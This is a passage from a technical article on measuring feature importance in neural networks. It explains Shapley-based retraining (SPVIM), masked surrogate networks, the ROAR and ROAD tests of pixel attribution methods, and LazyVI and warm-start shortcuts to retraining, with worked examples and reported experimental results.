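Another way to estimate the population Shapley value is to retrain on only some of the subsets. Williamson and Feng took this approach in *Efficient Nonparametric Statistical Inference on Population Feature Importance Using Shapley Values* (2020), and called the measure SPVIM. The analyst draws subsets at random, trains a model on each, measures how well it predicts, and recovers the scores from a weighted regression like the one in SHAP. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies SPVIM as removing inputs in the same way as the 2009 method of Štrumbelj and colleagues, but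 explaining the loss over a dataset instead of a single prediction.

SPVIM doesn't need a model of how the inputs depend on one another, because each new network learns to predict as well as it can from the inputs it has. With 20 inputs and 500 sampled subsets, it takes 500 trainings instead of about a million. That is still about 24 times as many as LOCO needs. Sampling subsets also adds a source of error that LOCO doesn't have.

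### One network trained with masked inputs

A compromise is to train one additional network that can predict from any subset of the inputs. Each training step replaces a random selection of inputs with a placeholder such as zero. The network also receives a list of the replaced inputs, so it can tell a missing value from a real zero. After training, the analyst can estimate the value of any subset using only forward passes. For 20 inputs, this requires two trainings in total, including the original network's.

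What the masked network estimates depends on its training target:

- If the target is the true outcome, the best prediction under squared error is E[Y | X_S], the same as that of a separate model trained on S. The scores then estimate population importance.
- If the target is the original network's prediction, the best prediction is E[f(X) | X_S], which is what conditional filling-in computes. The scores then describe the original network. Researchers call a network of this kind a surrogate.

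For the network that computes 2.55 X₂ + X₃, perfect training would give X₁ a Shapley value of 3.54 with the true outcome as the target and 3.29 with a surrogate.

In the three-input example, a masked network has to return 2.58 X₁ when given only X₁, 2.55 X₂ when given only X₂, and 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ when given both. With 20 inputs there are about a million such rules, and the network will train on most of them rarely or never. If it learns some of them badly, the extra error distorts the scores, just as a badly trained reduced model distorts LOCO scores.

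The method for choosing which inputs to hide also matters. If training hides each of 20 inputs with probability ½, only about one training example in 50,000 has exactly one visible input. But the Shapley formula requires accurate predictions from single inputs, because every order of adding inputs starts with one. A simple remedy is to choose the number of visible inputs first, with every number equally likely, and then choose which ones.

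### Credit for an input outside the formula

The main objection to Shapley values also applies when every model is perfect. In the earlier example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is Y = ZW + noise, and Q is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. Q does not appear in the formula and has zero conditional importance.

None of the three inputs has any value alone. Z and W together have a value of 1, which is all of the explainable variance. W and Q together have a value of ρ², because Q gives an estimate of Z. Z and Q have no value without W. The table shows what each input adds in each of the six possible orders.

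| Order | Z adds | W adds | Q adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z, Q, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W, Z, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Q, Z | 1 − ρ² | 0 | ρ² |
| Q, Z, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, W, Z | 1 − ρ² | ρ² | 0 |
| Average | ½ − ρ²/3 | ½ + ρ²/6 | ρ²/6 |

Q contributes only when it comes after W and before Z, so its Shapley value is ρ²/6. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores are 0.23 for Z, 0.635 for W and 0.135 for Q. Q therefore gets more than half as much credit as Z, although the outcome does not depend on Q once Z is known.

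A scientist looking for the inputs that generate the outcome would regard the score for Q as a mistake. No amount of data would correct the score, because it is the true population value. Someone deciding whether to pay for a measurement of Q in addition to Z and W would also regard it as a mistake, because the measurement would be worthless. LOCO would correctly give Q a score of zero.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, by contrast, don't consider it an error to give Q credit for shared information. Q helps predict the outcome for anyone who knows W but not Z. For example, if Z requires an expensive scan and Q is a cheap blood test, a hospital without a scanner could use Q instead. They recommend Shapley values when several correlated measurements reflect the same underlying quantity and the analyst has to divide the credit among them.

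Even for that purpose, the scores depend on which columns are in the dataset. Without Q, Z and W would each score ½. As ρ approaches 1 and Q becomes a copy of Z, the scores approach ⅙ for Z, ⅙ for Q and ⅔ for W. Adding a redundant column therefore raises W's score from ½ to ⅔ and lowers the combined score of Z and its copy from ½ to ⅓. The analyst can prevent this by treating Z and Q as a single player in the game, so that the pair and W each score ½ at any correlation.

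## Retraining as a test of importance scores: the ROAR experiment on ImageNet

LOCO and SPVIM retrain a network to calculate importance scores. Retraining can also test scores from a method that needs less computation, such as integrated gradients. Any such test is indirect, because nobody knows the correct scores for a network trained on real photographs.

In the deletion test, which is the simplest, the analyst replaces an image's highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value such as black or grey, runs the same trained network again, and records how far its confidence in the original class falls. A ranking counts as better if confidence falls faster. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) blackened the pixels of an albatross photograph in the order given by integrated gradients, and the network stopped recognising the bird after about 27% of them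 were blackened. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

### Unfamiliar images

The deletion test has the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance. A network may fail on a photograph covered in grey specks even if the specks hide only unimportant pixels, so the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, all applied to the same image classifier. The ranking of the methods changed depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single value, a local average or a scrambled patch.

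In a linear model, setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's weight times its value, which is also its integrated gradient relative to a black baseline. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so for a given amount of noise, the size of the change depends only on the weight, which is the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is optimal when pixels are set to zero, and that the plain gradient is optimal when noise is added. They also found a trade-off among existing replacements, because those that removed more information from an image made it less familiar to the network.

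### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training new networks on the altered images, so that the images would no longer be unfamiliar. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Its lead author, Sara Hooker, is not the Hooker of *Please Stop Permuting Features*.) Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and has four steps:

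1. Train a network on the original images, and use the method under test to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring fraction of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as a better ranking.

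ROAR deletes different pixels from each image, whereas LOCO deletes the same column from every example.

Hooker and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10,  y = 1 if z > 0

Here z is a hidden signal that determines the class, and the vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only the first four of the 16 inputs carry the signal. All 16 also contain a share of a common disturbance η, and each has its own noise ε. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and deleted inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, this ranking looked good because accuracy fell quickly, probably because the model had been using those 12 inputs to subtract the disturbance from the other four. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all 12 uninformative inputs,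 75% of the total, had been deleted.

### Results for 18 estimators

The main experiment covered 18 estimators and three collections of photographs: ImageNet (1.28 million training images of many kinds of object), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For each estimator and collection, Hooker and colleagues made five altered datasets by deleting the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels, and five more for the reverse test by keeping those pixels and deleting the rest. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on each of the resulting 540 datasets, for a total of 2,700 networks.

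Two controls ranked pixels without using the trained network, one at random and the other with an edge detector called a Sobel filter. ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on clean ImageNet images. When 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, so most of the accuracy lost in the ordinary deletion test was due to the images being unfamiliar to the network.

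The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, after deletion of the top 90% of pixels.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
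| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every fraction deleted, but in their table guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10% (58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap).

Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. On Birdsnap, deleting 90% of the pixels in SmoothGrad's order left accuracy at 65.02%, almost as high as on clean images. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so these two variants give nearly the same scores when positive and negative gradients cancel across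 the noisy copies. Squaring a single map, which ranks pixels by absolute score, made the three basic methods only slightly better than random, so squaring alone explains only a small part of the improvement.

The reverse test gives a reason to doubt that the basic methods are worse than guessing. On Birdsnap, networks reached 62.64% accuracy when trained on only the top tenth of pixels by integrated gradients, 60.30% (the figure in the table) when trained on only the bottom tenth, and 37.24% when trained on a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were much more useful than a random selection, which couldn't happen if the ranking were arbitrary. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the reverse test because it separated the methods less clearly, but later work suggests two explanations for the pattern.

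### The network under test and the retrained network

One objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of networks other than the one whose scores it is testing. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after a deletion, the original network very likely used the deleted pixels. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels weren't useful to the original network or other pixels contain the same information. They accept that in the second case a good ranking can do badly on the test, and they recommend deleting several different fractions of the pixels, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last of the redundant pixels is gone. That works only if the method ranks all the redundant pixels highly. If the original network uses only one of two identical inputs, a method that correctly gives a high score to that input alone will leave the other in place for the retrained network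 to use.

The network from the three-input example that computes 2.55 X₂ + X₃ and ignores X₁ shows the difficulty. It relies far more on X₂ than on X₃ (6.50 against 1.00). But retraining without X₂ raises the lowest achievable risk by only 0.27, because X₁ can replace X₂, while retraining without X₃ raises it by 1. A ranking that put X₃ first would therefore do better under ROAR, although it is wrong about the network.

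For models that ignore some of their inputs, such as very small decision trees, Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting the ignored inputs before retraining or recomputing the scores after each retraining. In the example, deleting X₁ beforehand would raise the measured effect of deleting X₂ to 6.50 and restore the right order. They consider this unnecessary for deep networks, which let every input contribute to the prediction. But a deep network can still use one input much less than the data would allow, and the analyst then has no list of ignored inputs to delete.

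ROAR is thus closer to a measure of population importance than of reliance. It also gives one result for a whole dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that tests based on retraining don't directly assess the explanation of any particular prediction.

### Information in the shape of the deletion

Retraining can make a good scoring method look bad, because the new network can learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good method gives the object's pixels the highest scores, so ROAR replaces them with grey. The retrained network can then solve the task by finding the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the method gets a bad result.

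In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much information a mask's shape alone contains. They trained a classifier on black-and-white masks showing only which pixels a method had selected from the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

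They express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an altered image x′, a class C and a mask M,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, which is what ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information that the mask itself gives about the class. The third is the class information that the mask would add to the altered image, and it offsets the second term only if the mask is hard to see. When the replacement is a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is about zero and all the class information in the mask counts against the method. A small network that Rong and colleagues trained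 to identify the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes.

Rong and colleagues make the replacement hard to see. They fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal neighbours, and add a little random noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all of them together. They then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

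| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the top pixels or the bottom pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deleting the top pixels or the bottom pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

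With the fixed colour, a method's rank when the highest-scored pixels were removed first did not predict its rank when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first. With the neighbour average, the two rankings mostly agreed, and retraining changed them little. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

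The new replacement also overturned one of the 2018 conclusions. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one smoothed by ordinary SmoothGrad ranked last when the top pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed grey, but first when they were replaced with the neighbour average. Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, since they could share a bias, but the reversal shows that SmoothGrad's low ranking in ROAR depended on the grey replacement.

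### Blurred maps and negative scores

ROAD shares at least one bias with ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of birds. Retrained networks were still 61.95% accurate after 90% of the pixels were deleted individually, but only 5.33% accurate when the same share was removed as a single randomly placed rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but not a gap that covers most of the bird. Neither kind of deletion uses information from a trained network, yet the rectangle's result is about as good as the best 2018 result on Birdsnap, 5.20%. The two datasets differ, so the comparison is only rough.

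Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods before deleting pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. In the unblurred maps, a simple measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction of pixels deleted.

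They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR result after losing all its information about the network. For example, an image might have two independent black-or-white pixels, with its class given by the colour of the first. A map marks the pixel that a particular network relies on, and some networks wrongly rely on the second. Replacing every map with one that always ranks the first pixel top improves the ROAR result, because deleting the top-ranked pixel then always removes the information about the class. But the new map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any of them.

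This casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to delete whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels, and they left the reason to future research. The two methods do find the object, which a random rectangle doesn't, but some of their lead may come from deleting pixels in large connected regions.

The basic methods probably did poorly for a different reason. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, repeated ROAR on three smaller image datasets and again found that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did worse than random. They attribute this to pixels with negative scores, which count as evidence against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image until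 the end.

Suppose a network treats large wheels as evidence for "truck" and against "car". ROAR deletes the wheels from pictures of trucks but leaves them in pictures of cars. A retrained network can then use wheels to recognise cars, more reliably than it could in the original images. This explains why the bottom tenth of pixels on Birdsnap was so informative, and why squaring the scores helped. In an example from Cai and colleagues, deleting pixels by absolute score lowered the accuracy of integrated gradients from above the random level to 6% below it.

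Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels and retrain on those. Under this test, integrated gradients did best on all three datasets. They take this as support for the test because theory predicts that result. The argument is somewhat circular, since an empirical test is meant to show whether methods with good theoretical properties also work in practice.

### Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP in regression

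Hama and colleagues applied both kinds of test to networks that predict numbers from tables. One network predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 inputs, nearly all of them yes-or-no. Another predicted the combined mass of two electrons in particle collisions at CERN from 16 measurements. They mainly compared integrated gradients with Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression.

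Without retraining, Kernel SHAP was generally the best of six methods, but its lead was small. Hama and colleagues replaced each house's inputs, one at a time, with those of a similar house that had a very different predicted price. They scored a ranking by the area between the resulting curve of predictions and a straight line. In the insertion test, Kernel SHAP scored 0.628, integrated gradients 0.572 and a random order −0.020. In the deletion test, Kernel SHAP scored 0.423 and integrated gradients 0.422. Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples for each explanation, whereas integrated gradients used 500 points on its path.

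For ROAR, the researchers replaced the top inputs with averages, or with the most common value for yes-or-no inputs, and retrained five times at each fraction of inputs replaced. On the housing data, integrated gradients did better than Kernel SHAP when both ranked inputs by absolute score, but neither did well. The error rose almost in a straight line as the fraction grew, so replacing the inputs that a method ranked highest raised the error about as much as replacing those it ranked lower. Ranking by signed scores did nearly as well as ranking by absolute scores, though it should have done clearly worse because the loss doesn't depend on the direction of an error.

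Hama and colleagues suggest that either both methods fail to find the important inputs, or most inputs can be reconstructed from the rest. The second explanation is plausible for the CERN data, where eight of the 16 measurements can be calculated from the other eight with simple formulas. In that case, integrated gradients' small lead on the housing data is weak evidence that it describes a network better than Kernel SHAP does.

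### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ROAR, sometimes in modified form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it one of the more defensible tests of attribution methods because it controls for unfamiliar images, but notes that the computation needed for retraining has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10 to support a new variant of integrated gradients. With half the pixels deleted, accuracy fell to about 30%, well below the accuracy for rival methods. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps with such results, so that readers can judge how much of the difference smoothness might explain.

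Other papers avoid full retraining. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together, uses ROAD because ordinary deletion creates artificial images and ROAR takes too much computing. Cai and colleagues object to replacements like ROAD's because integrated gradients measures importance relative to a particular baseline, such as black, so a test that fills in something else measures something different. They retrain only the final layer of the trained network, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual passes through it, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Keeping the other layers fixed also ties the result more closely to the network under test. Another way to save computing is to approximate the retrained networks.

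For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) averages each method's scores over all the training examples to get a single ranking. It then replaces the top-ranked columns with their averages in every example and retrains. It uses an income dataset with 104 inputs and a credit card default dataset with 23. Because the same columns are removed from every example, the pattern of removal can't reveal the class. This makes the test a form of LOCO for groups of inputs, and correlated columns can still hide each other's importance.

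The 2018 ranking of methods has not held up as a general guide. Cai and colleagues used their faster test on two ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, the type of network used in the original experiment, methods that use a baseline generally did better than those that don't, and a smoothed version of integrated gradients did best. On SwinT, a transformer classifier, ordinary integrated gradients did no better than random, whether the test deleted the most or the least important pixels first.

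One of their possible explanations is that contributions cancel along the straight path from the baseline. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two inputs are equal at every point on the path, so the gradients and both scores are zero. Yet changing either input alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output to 1. The smoothed version adds noise to the points, which moves them off the line where the inputs are equal. It performed well on SwinT too.

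## Approximating the retrained network: lazy training

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a new network for every input it scores, usually from random weights. Much of that training repeats what the full network has already learned. In the three-input example, removing X₁ changes only the best weight on X₂, from 1.2 to 2.55, but a network retrained from scratch has to learn the weight on X₃ again as well. Gao and colleagues start from the trained network instead and estimate only the change in its weights. Their method, LazyVI, takes its name from "lazy training", in which a network's weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model. (VI stands for variable importance.)

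### Estimating the change in the weights

To score input j, LazyVI follows these steps:

1. Train the full network on the training examples.
2. Set input j to its average in every example.
3. Run the trained network on the altered training examples and record each remaining error eᵢ, the outcome minus the prediction.
4. For each altered example, compute gᵢ, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. (Integrated gradients uses the gradient with respect to the inputs.)
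5. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the errors from the gradients. It has one coefficient per weight.
6. Add the coefficients to the weights.
7. On held-out examples, subtract the full network's loss from the corrected network's loss with input j still at its average.

Mean replacement skips steps 3 to 6. The ridge regression chooses the change in the weights, ω, that minimises

Σᵢ (eᵢ − ω · gᵢ)² + λ‖ω‖²

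The penalty λ discourages large changes. Without it, a network with more weights than training examples would usually have many equally good solutions. Gao and colleagues choose λ separately for each input by cross-validation. (They write the objective with an average in place of the sum, but their proof uses the sum.)

The regression relies on a linear approximation. If the weights θ change by a small amount ω, the output changes by about ω times the gradient:

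f_{θ+ω}(x) ≈ f_θ(x) + ω · g(x)

The network in the three-input example is linear in its weights, so the approximation is exact. When X₁ is set to its average of 0, the gradient is (0, X₂, X₃) and the remaining error is 1.5 X₁ plus noise. The best prediction of that error is 1.35 X₂, so with n training examples, the ridge regression adds about 1.35 / (1 + λ/n) to the weight on X₂.

| Penalty λ | New weight on X₂ | Score for X₁ |
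|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.43 |
| √n, with n = 1,000 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| n | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Extremely large | 1.20 | 2.25 |

A small penalty gives the retraining score, and an extremely large one gives the mean-replacement score. A penalty that is too large therefore makes an input look more important than it is.

Most networks aren't linear in their weights, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, but a linear approximation is more accurate in wider networks. Suppose a network passes X₂ through m hidden units, each of which multiplies it by two weights, then adds the results and divides by √m. The weights have mixed signs and a mean square of 1, and the overall coefficient on X₂ is 1.2. The smallest change in the weights that should add 1.35 to this coefficient under the linear approximation actually adds 1.35 + 0.55/m. The excess is about 0.05 with 10 units and 0.01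 with 50. In a wider network, each weight moves less, so the products of two changes become negligible.

The approximation also needs good starting weights. When Gao and colleagues applied the same correction to a network with random weights, the scores were much less accurate and more variable.

### What the theorem guarantees

Gao and colleagues prove that the corrected network's distance from the best predictor without input j shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4). The main conditions are:

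- The penalty λ grows in proportion to √n. The part of the error due to noise is proportional to 1/√λ, which gives n^(−1/4).
- The network's width also grows in proportion to √n, so that the error of the linear approximation shrinks at the same rate.
- The gradient changes smoothly as the weights change.
- The gradients are rich enough to represent the gap between the mean-replacement prediction and the best prediction without the input.
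- The noise has light tails, and the sum of the squared gradients grows no faster than n.

They conclude that the importance score has an error of order n^(−1/2) and is approximately normal in large samples, which would justify a confidence interval like the one for LOCO. But Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* that the general theory behind that interval requires the model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), not just at that rate. The smoothness condition is also a problem, because the experiments used ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump.

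If the theorem's conclusion holds, LazyVI is as precise as LOCO in large samples, because the two have the same limiting variance (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025, *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*). The paper also shows that the generalised covariance measure can be more precise than either. This method fits one model that predicts the outcome from the other inputs and another that predicts input j from them, then averages the product of the two models' errors. In the three-input example with a noise variance of 1, the paper's formula implies that LOCO needs about 2.6 times as many examples as the generalised covariance measure to measure X₁ with the same relative precision. However, the generalised covariance measure requires two trainings per input and can miss an input entirely. For instance, if Y = X² plus noise and X is symmetric around zero,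 it gives X a score of zero.

### Speed and accuracy in small networks

Most of Gao and colleagues' tests used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. For a classification task with four independent inputs, two of them relevant, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the choice of penalty, and retraining took 7.5 seconds. The 95% confidence intervals from both methods contained the true importance about as often as they should.

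This was an easy test of accuracy because mean replacement would have given the right score without any correction. The probability of the positive class depended on 2.5 X₁ + 3.5 X₂, and the score was the loss in classification accuracy. With X₁ set to its mean of zero, a perfect network would predict the positive class whenever X₂ is positive, which is also the best rule for a network retrained without X₁.

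In a harder test, Gao and colleagues raised the correlation between X₁ and X₂ in the equation from the three-input example, with three irrelevant inputs added. The gap between the mean-replacement and LazyVI scores grew with the correlation, as the theory predicts. The confidence intervals had good coverage for the three relevant inputs but poor coverage for the irrelevant ones, a known problem when the true importance is zero. Wider networks gave better coverage but took longer to correct.

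They also applied the method to climate simulations, predicting winter precipitation in the southwestern United States from ten indices of the previous summer's sea surface temperatures. Several indices describe parts of the Pacific associated with El Niño, and two of them, Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, cover overlapping areas. Compared with retraining, mean replacement greatly overstated the importance of those two, while LazyVI's estimates were much closer. As with LOCO, low scores for two similar inputs don't show that El Niño is unimportant.

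A larger experiment replaced the indices with temperatures at 220 points in the Pacific and used hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. Gao and colleagues removed between 10% and 99% of the points, either at random or in order of their gradient scores, as in the ROAR test. LazyVI closely matched the errors of the retrained networks, while mean replacement greatly overstated them. The order of removal made little difference, so the experiment provides little evidence about the gradient scores. LazyVI took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2, a much smaller reduction in time than in the four-input test.

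The same correction can speed up the estimation of Shapley values. With 100 inputs and SPVIM's random sampling of subsets, retraining took 273 seconds per dataset and LazyVI took 50. The two methods generally gave similar scores. The scores of irrelevant inputs varied less with LazyVI because the penalty limits how much a corrected network can fit noise in the 500 training examples.

These networks are tiny for deep learning. Leaving out constant terms, the four-input network has 250 weights and the 220-input network has about 27,000. The regression needs a matrix of gradients with one row per training example and one column per weight, and a new matrix for every input removed. For 1,000 examples and 250 weights, the matrix has 250,000 entries. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a network with 25 million weights, about the size of ResNet-50, it would have 32 trillion entries,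 or 128 terabytes at four bytes each.

An equivalent calculation uses the matrix of dot products between the examples' gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel. The size of this matrix depends on the number of examples, not the number of weights. But Singh and colleagues point out that this calculation also becomes impractical for a dataset like UK Biobank, which has over 500,000 participants. The matrix would have at least 250 billion entries.

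### Continuing to train for a few steps

Another option is to set input j to its average and continue training briefly from the full network's weights. Starting from trained weights is called a warm start, and ending training before the loss stops falling is called early stopping. Ordinary gradient descent can process the examples in small batches, so it doesn't need the large matrix.

The number of steps acts much like the penalty in LazyVI. In the three-input example, suppose each step closes a tenth of the gap between the current weight on X₂ and 2.55. The score for X₁ is 2.25 before the first step, 0.65 after ten steps and 0.43 after 30. Stopping too soon therefore overstates the importance of X₁, and training for too long can fit noise in the training examples.

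Gao and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They removed pixels in random order and took a single training step from the full network's weights. This was about five times faster than full retraining and gave nearly identical accuracy. Accuracy with full retraining stayed fairly high until about 75% of the pixels had been removed. They had no theoretical guarantee for the method at the time.

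Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, supplied one for wide, fully connected networks and for a type of gradient-boosted decision trees. They divide the error after a given number of steps into three parts. The remaining distance from the best reduced model falls with each step. The error from fitting noise rises, and so does their bound on the error from the network not being exactly linear in its weights. Their stopping rule balances the three, and the average squared distance from the best reduced model then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2).

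That rate corresponds to a distance of n^(−1/4), again only borderline for a confidence interval. Sun and Raskutti prove a faster rate for ReLU networks that have no constant terms and whose inputs are scaled to unit length. With p inputs, their rate for the squared distance is n^(−p/(p+1)). For ten inputs this is about n^(−0.91), which is fast enough for a confidence interval. The theorem requires a sufficiently wide network but doesn't specify the width. The stopping rule depends on the noise level and on how far the full network is from the best reduced one, neither of which an analyst would know. The analyst could instead stop when the loss on a separate validation set stops improving, but the theorem doesn't cover that rule.

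Sun and Raskutti report that the method was faster than retraining and more accurate than mean replacement in simulations and on flue gas emissions data.

### An extension to binary classification

In July 2026, Singh and colleagues adapted LazyVI to two-class outcomes. They replaced the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression, which adjusts the trained network's output to fit the class labels. The score is the rise in cross-entropy on held-out examples.

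Their analysis gives an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), as the general theory requires. It assumes that the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel fall quickly enough, that the penalty lies within a certain range, and that the number of weights grows more slowly than √n / log n. The last condition conflicts with Gao and colleagues' theorem, in which the width alone grows in proportion to √n. The simulated networks that Singh and colleagues tested also had about 3,000 weights, whereas √n / log n is about 8 with 5,000 examples. No single network can violate a condition on growth rates, but the theorem may not describe networks of this size well.

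The theorem's normal approximation, like the interval for LOCO, fails when an input's importance is exactly zero, which is the case the test assumes. Evidence that the test controls false positives therefore has to come from simulations.

Singh and colleagues simulated datasets of 5,000 examples with ten independent inputs, nine of which affected the outcome. They compared LazyVI with ordinary logistic regression and with dnn-inference, a software package for testing the inputs of deep networks. When the effects were nonlinear, LazyVI detected each relevant input in at least 96% of datasets. Logistic regression detected three of them in only 3% to 4% of datasets, and the detection rates of dnn-inference ranged from 2% to 85%. LazyVI wrongly selected the irrelevant input in 4.7% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. It took roughly a fifth to a quarter as long as dnn-inference. Because the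 inputs were independent, the simulation did not test how well LazyVI works when inputs are correlated.

Images are a harder test because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Singh and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the digits 8 and 9 in MNIST, then replaced regions of the image with their average values. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for half of the image and for the seven-by-seven square where the lower loop of an 8 closes.

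| Region removed | Mean replacement | LazyVI | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 1.050 | 0.129 | 0.075 |
| Square at the loop of the 8 | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.029 |

Guessing between two equally common classes gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, so no region's importance can exceed that. The mean-replacement score for the bottom half is above this limit, so the network predicted worse from the altered images than it would have by guessing. LazyVI removed most of the excess, but its score was still 72% above the retraining score, compared with only about 7% for the small square. Removing a larger region requires a larger change in the weights, which the penalty limits and the linear approximation captures less well.

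The results for less important regions are unclear. The paper gives two LazyVI scores for the top half, 0.034 and 0.005, and only the higher one is statistically significant.

The time saved is also uncertain. The final LazyVI fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but the LazyVI figure excludes the 30 fits used to choose the penalty. If each of those took as long as the final fit, LazyVI would need about 140 seconds per region, several times as long as retraining. Singh and colleagues suggest that starting each fit from an earlier solution, or using a different optimiser, could reduce the time.

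LazyVI was also used to test 15,837 gene expression measurements from 521 people for an association with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Each test used a separate network that received one gene's expression along with age, sex, years of education and the number of copies of APOE4, a known genetic risk factor. Each gene therefore still required one full training, and LazyVI avoided only the second. None of its ten most significant genes were among the top ten from logistic regression. Earlier studies link some genes on each list to the disease, but nobody knows the full set of relevant genes, so we can't tell from this comparison which list is better.

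Singh and colleagues leave convolutional networks, transformers and networks with far more weights than examples to future work. The fast version of ROAR that Cai and colleagues ran on ImageNet classifiers avoids the size problem by retraining only the final layer. The output scores are exactly linear in that layer's weights, so this method doesn't have LazyVI's approximation error. But the earlier layers can't adjust to the missing pixels, so any information that only they could recover still counts towards the pixels' importance.

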